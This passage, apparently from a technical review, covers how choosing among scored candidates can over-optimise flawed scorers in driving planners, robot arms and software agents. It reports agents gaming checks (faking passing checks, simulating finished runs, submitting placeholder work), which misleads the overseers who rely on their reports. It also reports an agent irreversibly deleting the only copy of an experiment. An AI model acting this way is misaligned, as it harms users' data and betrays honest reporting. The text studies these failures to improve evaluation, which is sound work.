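| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
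| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All six gained points, and five got worse on direction and smoothness, although Qwen-Drive's change in direction and GTRS-Dense's change in jitter could be due to chance. NoRD improved on both measures, though it was trained on the same reward as ReCogDrive. Zhu and colleagues note that NoRD started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may exclude strange plans, but the study didn't test this.

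NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091 even though its plans became slower and shorter. Plans that fail a gate get no credit for progress, and the share that passed the gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among plans that passed, average progress barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. The higher progress score therefore came from fewer crashes and road departures.

### Thresholds and requested motion

The score does not measure direction, which is an example of omission, the simplest of three blind spots that Zhu and colleagues describe. Thresholds can also hide differences in behaviour that the score does measure. Only 0.14% of about 290,000 trajectories failed the comfort test, so almost every trajectory gets the same two points for comfort, and the test rarely affects the ranking. One of the test's six checks can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero.

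Thresholds also produce ties. DiffusionDrive v2 proposes 800 candidates for each scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes several candidates shared the highest PDMS. On average, about 147 candidates were tied. Heading jitter among the tied candidates ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, so a smooth trajectory could have the same score as a very wobbly one.

A continuous comfort score would break some of these ties, but it wouldn't necessarily favour smooth plans. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with three continuous versions, DiffusionDrive v2 kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over v1. All three versions still measured the simulated motion, after the controller had smoothed out much of the wobble.

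PDMS still doesn't capture this gap between requested and executed motion. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The researchers also smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's planned positions before the controller followed them, which removed 70% to 74% of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. Optimising a planner for PDMS therefore does little to discourage wobbly plans.

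That may be harmless if every car has a controller that smooths its plans in the same way. To see what happens otherwise, Zhu and colleagues used a simulator in which the planner makes a new plan every half second. In one setting, the usual controller followed the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulated car moved exactly as the plan requested. The table gives the change in PDMS from reinforcement learning on 288 difficult scenes:

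| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

The same training made three of the four planners perform better with the controller but worse with playback. It cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback.

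Repeated planning seems to be an important part of the problem. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car followed only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan usually raised the speed again. In 196 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment, compared with only one scene before reinforcement learning. A car can keep accelerating this way until it leaves the road, even if every plan has it braking half a second later. When the researchers kept the first plan for the whole four seconds, switching to playback changed the score by only 0.005. They don't claim to have found the exact cause of the reversal.

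Some of the apparent gains disappeared under EPDMS. In its official two-stage test, ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive still stayed on the road more often and made more progress after training, but their extended comfort fell sharply. Their overall scores showed no clear change, while NoRD's rose by 0.079.

### Searching for higher-scoring trajectories

A planner can also use its scoring function to search for new trajectories. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, a method that does this without retraining the planner. TOAD generates 64 variations of the planner's chosen trajectory, scores them, and keeps the best eight. It generates the next 64 around those eight and usually repeats this for five rounds. The objective also penalizes discomfort and moving far from the original plan.

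The search improved two planners when it used the scorer from one of them, DrivoR. DrivoR's EPDMS rose from 54.6 to 56.3 out of 100, and that of a weaker planner, iPad, rose from 34.7 to 49.8. But using two other scorers lowered DrivoR's EPDMS to 24.7 and 40.1. Both had learned from a fixed list of trajectories, whereas DrivoR's scorer had learned from newly generated ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that this made DrivoR's scorer more reliable on the unfamiliar trajectories that the search finds.

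Li and colleagues tried to improve scorers by adding near misses to the scorers' training data. They moved recorded human trajectories towards the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead, so that some narrowly passed the gates and others narrowly failed. This raised the EPDMS of two planners by only 0.4 and 0.3 points out of 100.

Even with the DrivoR scorer, iPad's results on a validation set peaked after five rounds of searching and then declined. Xu and colleagues also tested safeguards for the two weaker scorers. The search stopped early if the scorer's confidence in its best trajectories fell too far, and the planner used the new trajectory only if its own scorer also scored it higher. These safeguards brought DrivoR back to 54.2 and 54.8, about where it had started.

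### Robot arms with errors in the prediction

The driving study mainly found faults in the formula. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied faults in the prediction by adding known errors to it. They controlled a simulated robot arm with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm's tasks included placing an apple on a plate and handing over a can of soda while avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. The team tested 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty, and ran each of the 60 resulting cases ten times in each condition.

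At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements, with N ranging from 1 to 75. The scorer simulated five steps of each one and calculated

score = 0.5 × safety + 0.5 × task progress

The safety score ranges from −1 to 0, where 0 means no predicted violation, and the progress score ranges from −1 to 1. The arm carried out five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and then the process started again.

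In one condition, the scorer's predictions of object positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In two others, the arm in the scorer's simulation responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The errors affected only the scorer, and an accurate simulator determined what actually happened. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

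| Condition | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, accurate prediction | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75 candidates, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| 75 candidates, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| 75 candidates, errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |

On average, selecting with a flawed prediction was still slightly better than not selecting. Across the three types of error, the robot kept about half of accurate prediction's improvement in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

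In some groups of tasks, larger values of N made results worse. On the hardest tasks near human hands, when the arm responded too strongly in the scorer's simulation, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a repeat with 18 runs per case, safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. In a task with a banana, violations rose from four episodes in ten at N = 5 to eight in ten at N = 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are. With only ten episodes per point, some reversals could also be due to chance.

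The clearest sign of over-optimisation is that the predicted score rises while the accurate score falls. On the easiest obstacle tasks, with errors in object positions, the average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 when N increased from 30 to 75. The accurate score of the same actions fell slightly, from 0.0229 to 0.0217, and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

### Accepted and missed violations

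A robot can choose an unsafe action either because the scorer accepts a predicted violation in exchange for progress, or because the scorer misses the violation. Suppose a person's hand is near the robot's path and there are three possible movements:

| Movement | Predicted safety | Actual safety | Predicted progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go far around the hand | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Brush against the hand | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
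| Pass close to the hand, and touch it | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The robot chooses the movement that passes close to the hand because the scorer fails to predict the contact. If that movement weren't available, the robot would choose one that brushes against the hand, because the extra progress outweighs the predicted violation. The scorer can favor a violation in this way even when its predictions are perfect. Weighting safety more heavily or filtering out plans with predicted violations can prevent this.

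A filter that rejects every movement with a predicted violation would remove only the one that brushes against the hand. The close pass has a perfect predicted safety score, so it would pass the filter and still be chosen for its progress. Adding the filter doesn't change the choice whenever the weighted score already picks a movement with no predicted violation, because that movement must have the most predicted progress of all those that pass. To catch a missed violation, the robot needs a better prediction or information that the scorer didn't use.

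Adding candidates also makes it more likely that the scorer will miss a violation. If 2% of candidates have a violation that the scorer can't detect, the chance that a batch contains at least one is about 10% with 5 candidates and 78% with 75. A dangerous candidate is chosen only if it also has the highest score, but taking a short cut past an obstacle often means faster progress, which can raise its score.

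Khattar and colleagues tested such a filter on saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the position errors. The number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from the way they counted, because they left out decisions in which every candidate had a predicted violation. There were 268 of these with 5 candidates and none with 75, so the count for 75 includes some difficult situations that the count for 5 doesn't. Missed violations also rose with more candidates under the weighted score, where the counts don't have this problem. They rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

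### Softer selection and recalibrated weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 candidates. In soft best-of-N, the robot draws a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(β × score / σ)

where σ is the typical spread of scores at one decision. A large β makes the robot almost always take the top candidate, and β = 0 ignores the scores. If two candidates differ by one σ, the better one is about 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 0.5, 7 times as likely at β = 2, and nearly 9 million times as likely at β = 16. Even at β = 16, though, a candidate that leads by only a tenth of σ is just 5 times as likely as its rival. This setting mostly affects the choice between near-ties.

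| Error in the prediction | Safe completion, top score → soft selection | Violations, top score → soft selection | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% | 8 |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% | 2 |

Two of these safe-completion results are higher than the 49.8% the robot achieved by taking the top score from an accurate prediction. The accurate score covers only the next five steps, so it is also an imperfect guide to finishing the task. But the differences are a few percentage points over 600 episodes, and the table shows some of the best of the four β values the team tried for each error, so the true benefit may be smaller.

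The other remedy was to change the weights on safety and progress. For each type of error, the team looked for weights that would select the actions with the best accurate scores on saved decisions. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, the new weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 compared with soft selection using the original weights. Episodes with a violation fell from 6 to 2.

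The results across all the test cases were mixed. With an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% and violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. With one that responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The team had fitted each of these pairs of weights on only three cases. For errors in object positions, the fit gave safety a weight of zero, presumably because the noisy positions made predicted contacts unreliable. Safe completion rose by about two points, but violations rose too. The new weights also changed how sharply the robot favoured high scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebalancing safety and progress.

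### Planning with rewards learned from people

Khattar and colleagues wrote their scoring rule by hand. A robot can also use a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of movements, just as the shop could learn which letters people find considerate. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested how well such rewards work as targets for planning.

Their planner starts from a policy that imitates earlier movements. At each step it makes 256 noisy copies of the policy's plan, simulates 20 steps of each, and scores them with the reward model. It then averages the plans, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ), carries out the first action of the average, and plans again. A large λ weights all plans about equally, which keeps the average close to the policy's plan, while a λ close to zero makes the planner follow only the top-scoring plan, as in best-of-N. In most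 tests the researchers used an accurate simulator, so any extra loss compared with planning on the true reward came from the reward model.

They compared the true reward that the robot earned in several simulated tasks:

| Method | Running robot | Drawer, 500 artificial labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 artificial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
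| Hard search on the true reward | 980 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search on the learned reward | 480 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search on the learned reward | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

Hard search helped when the planner used the true reward, but with the learned reward it did worse than no search. On the drawer task with human labels, the true reward fell by 76%, and the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the imitation policy opened it in all 10. In a recorded run, the arm made a pulling motion about 10 centimetres in front of the handle without touching it.

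Search with a learned reward improved results on a window-opening task at every number of labels tested, and with 2,000 artificial labels it no longer did harm on the drawer task. On a hopping robot, hard search lowered the return even with the true reward, because the 20-step plans were too short to show that the robot would later fall over.

On the usual test, the human-trained reward model correctly predicted 97% of the choices in comparisons it wasn't trained on, the best result of any model in the study. The problem was the 55 of 300 pairs in which the person couldn't tell which movement was better. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true reward instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened the drawer when they left out the 55 close pairs, but it still did so in 6 of 10 runs when they left out 55 random pairs. The planner needs to distinguish between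 256 similar plans, so the easy comparisons taught the model little that was useful for planning.

The model trained on 500 artificial labels shows the same gap. It got 88% of new comparisons right, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Developers therefore have to test a reward model on the plans it will choose between to find out whether it is good enough for planning.

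Best-of-N had a similar problem when the scorer was trained on 500 artificial comparisons. Taking the highest-scoring of 16 noisy actions gave a lower return than taking one noisy action, on both the drawer and the plate task. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single action at every N tested.

#### How hard to search

Bakshi and Bose also derive how much a planner can safely rely on its scores. Suppose it chooses at random among the best k of N plans, and the scorer's errors on those N plans have a standard deviation of σ. The gain over choosing a random plan is then guaranteed to be at least

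predicted gain − σ × √(N/k − 1)

The last term is the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the plans that the planner favours. For example, if 256 plans have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5:

| Plans kept | Predicted gain | Largest possible loss from errors | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |
| Best 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
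| Best 128 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |

Choosing only the top-scoring plan gives the highest predicted gain but no useful guarantee. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no selection method can guarantee a gain, and the safest option is not to search. The guarantee is cautious because it assumes errors are placed as badly as possible, which is rare in practice.

σ is unknown, so Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans. Someone ranks each pair, and the share that the scorer ranks the same way determines how hard the planner searches. If the share is 50%, the scores are no better than guessing and the planner doesn't use them. At 75%, the estimated correlation is 0.71 and the planner searches moderately. The method also replaces the exponential weights with weights proportional to how far a plan's score exceeds a cut-off.

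With pairs ranked by true reward, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the drawer and plate settings in the table, and kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return with artificial labels. With the human-trained model, it always chose not to search. This caution hurt its results on the window task, where searching harder would have helped.

A real robot can't access the true reward, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model did this, the planner relied too heavily on the scores and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Both people had marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, which left mostly easy pairs and made the scorer look better than it was. After a correction for the ties, the planner also succeeded in all 10 runs with the first person's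 rankings.

Collecting labels on the movements that the planner produced helped even more. When half of the 500 artificial labels were for the planner's own attempts, hard search on the drawer task scored 834 instead of 504. When the planner also penalised plans on which five reward models disagreed, it scored 975 and opened the drawer every time, which was better than the imitation policy. These experiments used small networks on simulated tasks, mostly with ten runs per result, and the two researchers provided the only human labels for the arm tasks.

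## Choosing among several attempts by a software agent

A software agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and uses each result to decide what to do next, often for dozens of steps. Suppose the kettle shop asks an agent to repair its website, which charges some customers twice for delivery. The shop could have the agent write several plans and choose one before any work starts. It could have the agent propose several commands at each step and run only the best. Or it could let the agent do the whole job several times, each time in a separate copy of the website, and keep the best attempt.

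### Plans, next actions and finished attempts

| | Plans | Next actions | Finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the scorer can see** | A page of text | The work so far and a few possible commands | The whole transcript, and perhaps the changed files |
| **Main cost** | Little | Extra proposals and judgements at every step | Several complete runs, each with its own copy of the website |
| **Main weakness** | The plan may assume something false about the code | A sensible command may lead nowhere | Any harm has already happened |

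A judge can read a plan in seconds and can prevent serious mistakes by doing so. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 6,967 mistakes that agents made in software and command-line tasks. The most common was an overall approach that couldn't solve the task. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of the first mistakes in runs that went wrong. A judge might notice a hopeless approach in a plan, but agents also made false assumptions about the code or the installed tools, which often become apparent only when the agent starts work.

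Scoring next actions lets the judge use what the agent has found so far. Kwok and colleagues had agents propose nine actions at each step and run the one with the best score. Compared with one proposal per step, this raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A 30-step job requires generating 270 actions with nine proposals per step, compared with 150 for five complete attempts.

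Finished attempts give a judge the most information, but choosing among them works only if the rejected ones can be discarded. If a shop ran five attempts at a software repair and each also refunded the customers who had paid twice, those customers would get five refunds, and picking the best attempt afterwards wouldn't bring the money back. The same applies to sending emails or deleting the only copy of a file. When an agent can't work in a disposable copy, someone has to score its plans or next actions before it carries them out.

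Damage can also go unnoticed in an attempt that looks successful. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still counted the task as solved. The team audited 2,518 runs and found 65 unsafe actions. None were required by the task, and 75% were irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a filter for dangerous commands would give little protection.

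The shop could also score unfinished attempts and stop the bad ones early. Kwok and colleagues found that a judge's scores generally rose as a successful attempt went on, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between step number and score. But the correlation was also high for failed attempts, at 0.77, so a rising score is only weak evidence that an attempt is going well.

### How LLM-as-a-Verifier chooses an attempt

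Kwok and colleagues released LLM-as-a-Verifier in July 2026. It chooses among finished attempts without training a new scorer. In the main coding tests the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model than most of those whose work it judged. The method has four parts:

1. **Fine-grained scores.** The judge reads the task and the transcripts of two attempts, then rates each attempt on a scale with 20 levels. The system takes the probability-weighted average.
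2. **Repeated judgements.** The judge does this eight times for each pair.
3. **Separate criteria.** It judges three questions separately: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.
4. **A tournament.** The system turns the ratings into preferences between attempts and picks the attempt with the best average result.

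The first three parts give attempt τ the score

R(τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, p(v_g) is the probability of level g, and φ(v_g) is that level's value. Suppose two attempts at the website repair average 16.2 and 12.4 on a scale from 1 to 20. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their scores are 0.80 and 0.60. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the better attempt 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 0.55 of a win, and the other attempt 0.45. Even the largest possible difference in ratings gives the better attempt only 0.73 of a win.

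Kwok and colleagues tested each part by counting how often the judge scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when the system used the probabilities of 20 score levels instead of one, and from 74.7% to 77.5% when it used 16 repeats instead of one. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with each criterion alone, and 78.3% with all three together. The three changes address different errors, but none has a large effect.

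One pair of attempts at speeding up a database query shows the benefit of finer scores. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The other agent stopped waiting and made its comparison on an altered copy of the database, which the judge detected but treated as a minor fault. Over 100 repeats, ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 put the successful attempt first 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would have given it about 56 wins. With 20 levels and probabilities, it won 77 times, but the failed attempt came first the other 23 times, which never happened with the ordinary ratings.

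The main results compare the chosen attempt with an average attempt and with a perfect selector, which finds a successful attempt whenever the pool contains one:

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

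The method achieved 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so its gain of 3.4 points is about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among patches from all three models added only 1.4 points to the 76.8% that the strongest model scored by itself.

Selection helped more when single attempts failed more often. In a weaker setup on Terminal-Bench with 20 attempts per task, an average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing among them by comparing every pair raised the success rate to 67.4%, and the tournament with three pivots reached 66.2% with about a third of the comparisons.

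Even a small pool of attempts can require many judgements. Five attempts form ten pairs, and comparing each pair eight times on each of three criteria takes 240 judgements. The judge has to read two long transcripts for each one.

### Scout, a small scorer trained on agents' mistakes

Rahman and colleagues instead trained a scorer called Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters. They used 1,904 runs from a set in which people had marked every step as correct or incorrect. Scout learned first from written explanations of the labels, then through reinforcement learning on its own judgements.

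Because most steps in a run are correct, the reward in that last stage had to discourage Scout from approving every step. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout recognised by the share of wrong steps it recognised, so approving everything scored zero. Averaging the two rates would have given that behaviour 0.5. For a failed run, the product made up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depended on whether Scout recognised that the run had failed.

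To choose among attempts, the system asks Scout whether each one is correct and takes the attempt with the highest probability of "yes". Rahman and colleagues used attempts that Kwok and colleagues had released:

| Selector | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

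Scout did better than two much larger models, and selecting with Gemini 3 Flash gave worse results on Terminal-Bench than not selecting. But Scout's training runs came from the same two families of benchmarks as the selection test. The team kept a separate test set for measuring how well Scout located mistakes, but doesn't mention checking for shared tasks in the selection test. Familiarity with the tasks may therefore explain part of the gain. On BixBench, a set of tasks in biology, which Scout hadn't trained on, selection raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. The manuscript is an unfinished draft, so its numbers may change.

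Another reason for caution about the SWE-bench Verified result is that the benchmark's tests are unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark as flawed in September. Scout's gain of 2.4 points equals 12 problems, so flawed tests could have affected it considerably.

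### When more attempts don't help

*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on much harder, specialised tasks in fields such as finance, robotics and cybersecurity. The agents worked from written instructions, and on average only 22.9% of attempts succeeded. A judge marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the system picked at random among the passes.

When GPT-5.2 chose among ten attempts per task, the success rate was 22.3%, slightly below that of a single attempt. A majority vote of three models reached 31.3%, and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could open files and run commands reached 33.9%. Both of these methods did better with five attempts than with ten.

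The judges' verdicts on 203 attempts, of which 47 had succeeded and 156 had failed, explain much of this:

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Success rate with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 47 | 80 of 156 | 22.3% |
| Claude agent | 38 of 47 | 105 of 156 | 33.9% |
| Claude agent with refined instructions | 34 of 47 | 71 of 156 | 45.5% |

GPT-5.2 accepted 47% of the successes and 51% of the failures, so an attempt that it accepted was no more likely to be good than any other. Suppose a share p of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures. In a large pool, the chance that a randomly picked pass is a real success is

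pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Once the pool contains a few accepted attempts, adding more brings in successes and failures in the same proportions, and only a better judge can raise the success rate. (The last column of the table averages over tasks, and the judges did better on some tasks than on others, so it doesn't match the overall counts.)

The refined instructions told the judge, a Claude agent, to write an inspection plan, look for specific evidence and record what it found. An automatic process had revised them several times, using the judge's errors on other tasks. With these instructions, the judge accepted slightly fewer successful attempts but far fewer failed ones, and the success rate generally rose as the pool of attempts grew. The first version of the instructions had lowered the success rate to 30.4%, so telling a judge to inspect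 more isn't enough.

These results come from 14 tasks, with eight draws of ten attempts for each, making 112 choices in total. Changing one of those choices would shift the result by more than GPT-5.2's shortfall, so the shortfall may be chance, as may the peaks at five attempts. The stronger finding is that GPT-5.2 gained nothing from using ten times as many attempts.

### Choosing an action for a different agent

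Plans and next actions have a problem that finished attempts don't, because their value depends on who carries them out. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied failed runs in which changing one action might have led to success. They defined the value of such a repair for a particular agent as

R = p(success with the new action) − p(success with the original action)

where the same agent completes the rest of the task in both cases. They estimated R by returning to that step and letting the agent finish several times.

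In one run in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, Qwen2.5-7B failed, and the best repair was to go to the fridge at the very start. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, going to the fridge helped most at step 20. It didn't help at the start because the larger model could already succeed from there without it. A developer who used the larger model to choose the repair would therefore have changed the wrong step for the smaller one.

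Liao and Liang measured the loss on 60 failures in each of two environments. When they chose repairs for the 7B agent using five trial runs by the 14B model instead of five by the agent itself, the agent's chance of success in ALFWorld was 0.25 lower. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, its average reward was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. These losses were 36% and 45% of the gain from good selection. More trials by the larger model hardly helped, since 20 of its runs per repair were no more useful than two of the agent's own.

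A newer version of the same agent was an even worse substitute. After one round of training on successful repairs, using the new version's trial runs to choose repairs for the old version lost 0.55 to 0.60, because the new version succeeded about equally often with repairs that made a large difference to the old one. The loss from using a different model was only 0.03 in a customer-service test, where choosing well gained only 0.10. The experiments used small models and changed only one action at a time.

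For choosing a plan, a few trial runs by the agent that will do the work are better than many by a stronger agent, provided that the first agent can return to the same starting point after each run. If a shop uses a cheap agent to repair its website, a plan preferred by a more powerful model may contain steps that the cheap agent can't complete. If the shop is choosing among finished attempts instead of plans, it only has to judge the results.

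### Running checks instead of reading a transcript

A judge that reads a transcript relies on what the agent recorded. If the agent wrote that the delivery charge was now correct, the judge has to decide whether to believe it. A checker could instead open the repaired website, place a test order and look at the total. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the order, whereas a second judge reading the transcript would rely on the same incomplete record.

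*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an attempt against a list of requirements. One language model writes the list from the task description without seeing the attempt, so the attempt can't lead it to set easier requirements. Another looks for gaps in the list, such as a case where every requirement is met but the task isn't done. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it in a copy of the computer as the attempt left it, and review whether the check tested the requirement.

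An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. A crashed check never counts as a pass. Evidence from the transcript can't settle a requirement about the finished files. The system ranks attempts by verdict, so a partly checked attempt ranks above one that it couldn't check.

Sun and colleagues compared this system with LLM-as-a-Verifier on five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Selection could matter in only 36 tasks, because in the others all five attempts had passed or all had failed. When both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna, this system, which ran checks, got credit for 30 of the 36 tasks, and LLM-as-a-Verifier, which read transcripts, got credit for 24. LLM-as-a-Verifier had reached about 28 with a different model and access to token probabilities.

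The scoring rule may favour the system that runs checks. A task earned credit if any attempt tied for first place had passed, even if another had failed. Five verdicts for five attempts can easily produce ties, and a user who had to pick one of the tied attempts would sometimes pick a failure. Sun and colleagues also criticise LLM-as-a-Verifier because 77% of its scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. But its formula limits how far apart scores can be, and close scores can still be in the right order.

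Running checks was also much slower. An attempt took about three minutes to make and tens of minutes to check, while comparing two transcripts took seconds. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether using the same computation for more attempts or more transcript judgements would have worked as well as running checks.

The system's mistakes show how a check can produce poor evidence. In two of the six tasks where it earned no credit, it verified a failed attempt because the check relied on the agent's own output. For example, it compared a repaired database with data the agent had recovered. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. One of these attempts had used a standard Python module that the task description didn't name. In the last two, it couldn't run the important checks. Replacing the model with a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected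 some errors on another task but not the circular database check or the overly literal reading.

The same checks can help an agent before it finishes. When Sun and colleagues sent failed checks back to a working agent, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without them. The agent took roughly ten times as long, and the team ran each task only once under each condition.

### Attempts that pass the check without doing the task

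In Sun and colleagues' study, one attempt at writing a fast program for a matrix calculation passed the benchmark's tests but broke a condition in the task description. After trying 4,083 inputs, the checking system found a valid one for which the program gave a wrong answer. The official tests had used only one matrix of each size, and the speed test did not check the answers. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it may have been an ordinary rounding error that the agent left in after its own testing revealed a similar failure. Rejecting this attempt would have counted against the checking system in the selection study, because the benchmark recorded the attempt as a success.

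Rahman and colleagues found that some agents submitted placeholder work, simulated a finished run or faked a passing check. The agents did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic test to detect it.

How evaluators count attempts that involve cheating can largely determine a measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted these attempts. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

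Choosing among several attempts can make the user more likely to receive a false repair. Suppose 20% of attempts repair a shop's website properly, another 10% only make a test order show the right total, and the shop's check accepts both kinds. With one attempt, the shop gets a false repair 10% of the time. If it makes ten attempts and picks at random among those that pass, it gets a real repair 65% of the time and a false one 32% of the time. To benefit from the extra attempts without this added risk, the shop should separately check how each attempt achieved its result and remove any that cheated before ranking the rest.

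## Why the top-scoring candidate can be a bad one

If a shop's check accepts false repairs, the shop can end up with a false repair more often when it makes more attempts. Scores have the same weakness, because every extra candidate is another chance for the scoring function to wrongly give a candidate the top score. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. For example, two invented scorers for the shop's letters make different kinds of mistakes. A noisy scorer makes a random error on every letter. A scorer with a blind spot judges 99% of letters perfectly and gives top marks to the other 1%, which are worthless.

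### A noisy scorer

Suppose the quality of the letters follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each letter's score is its quality plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Quality and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a letter with a score of *s* has an expected quality of *s*/2.

| Letters compared | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
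|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

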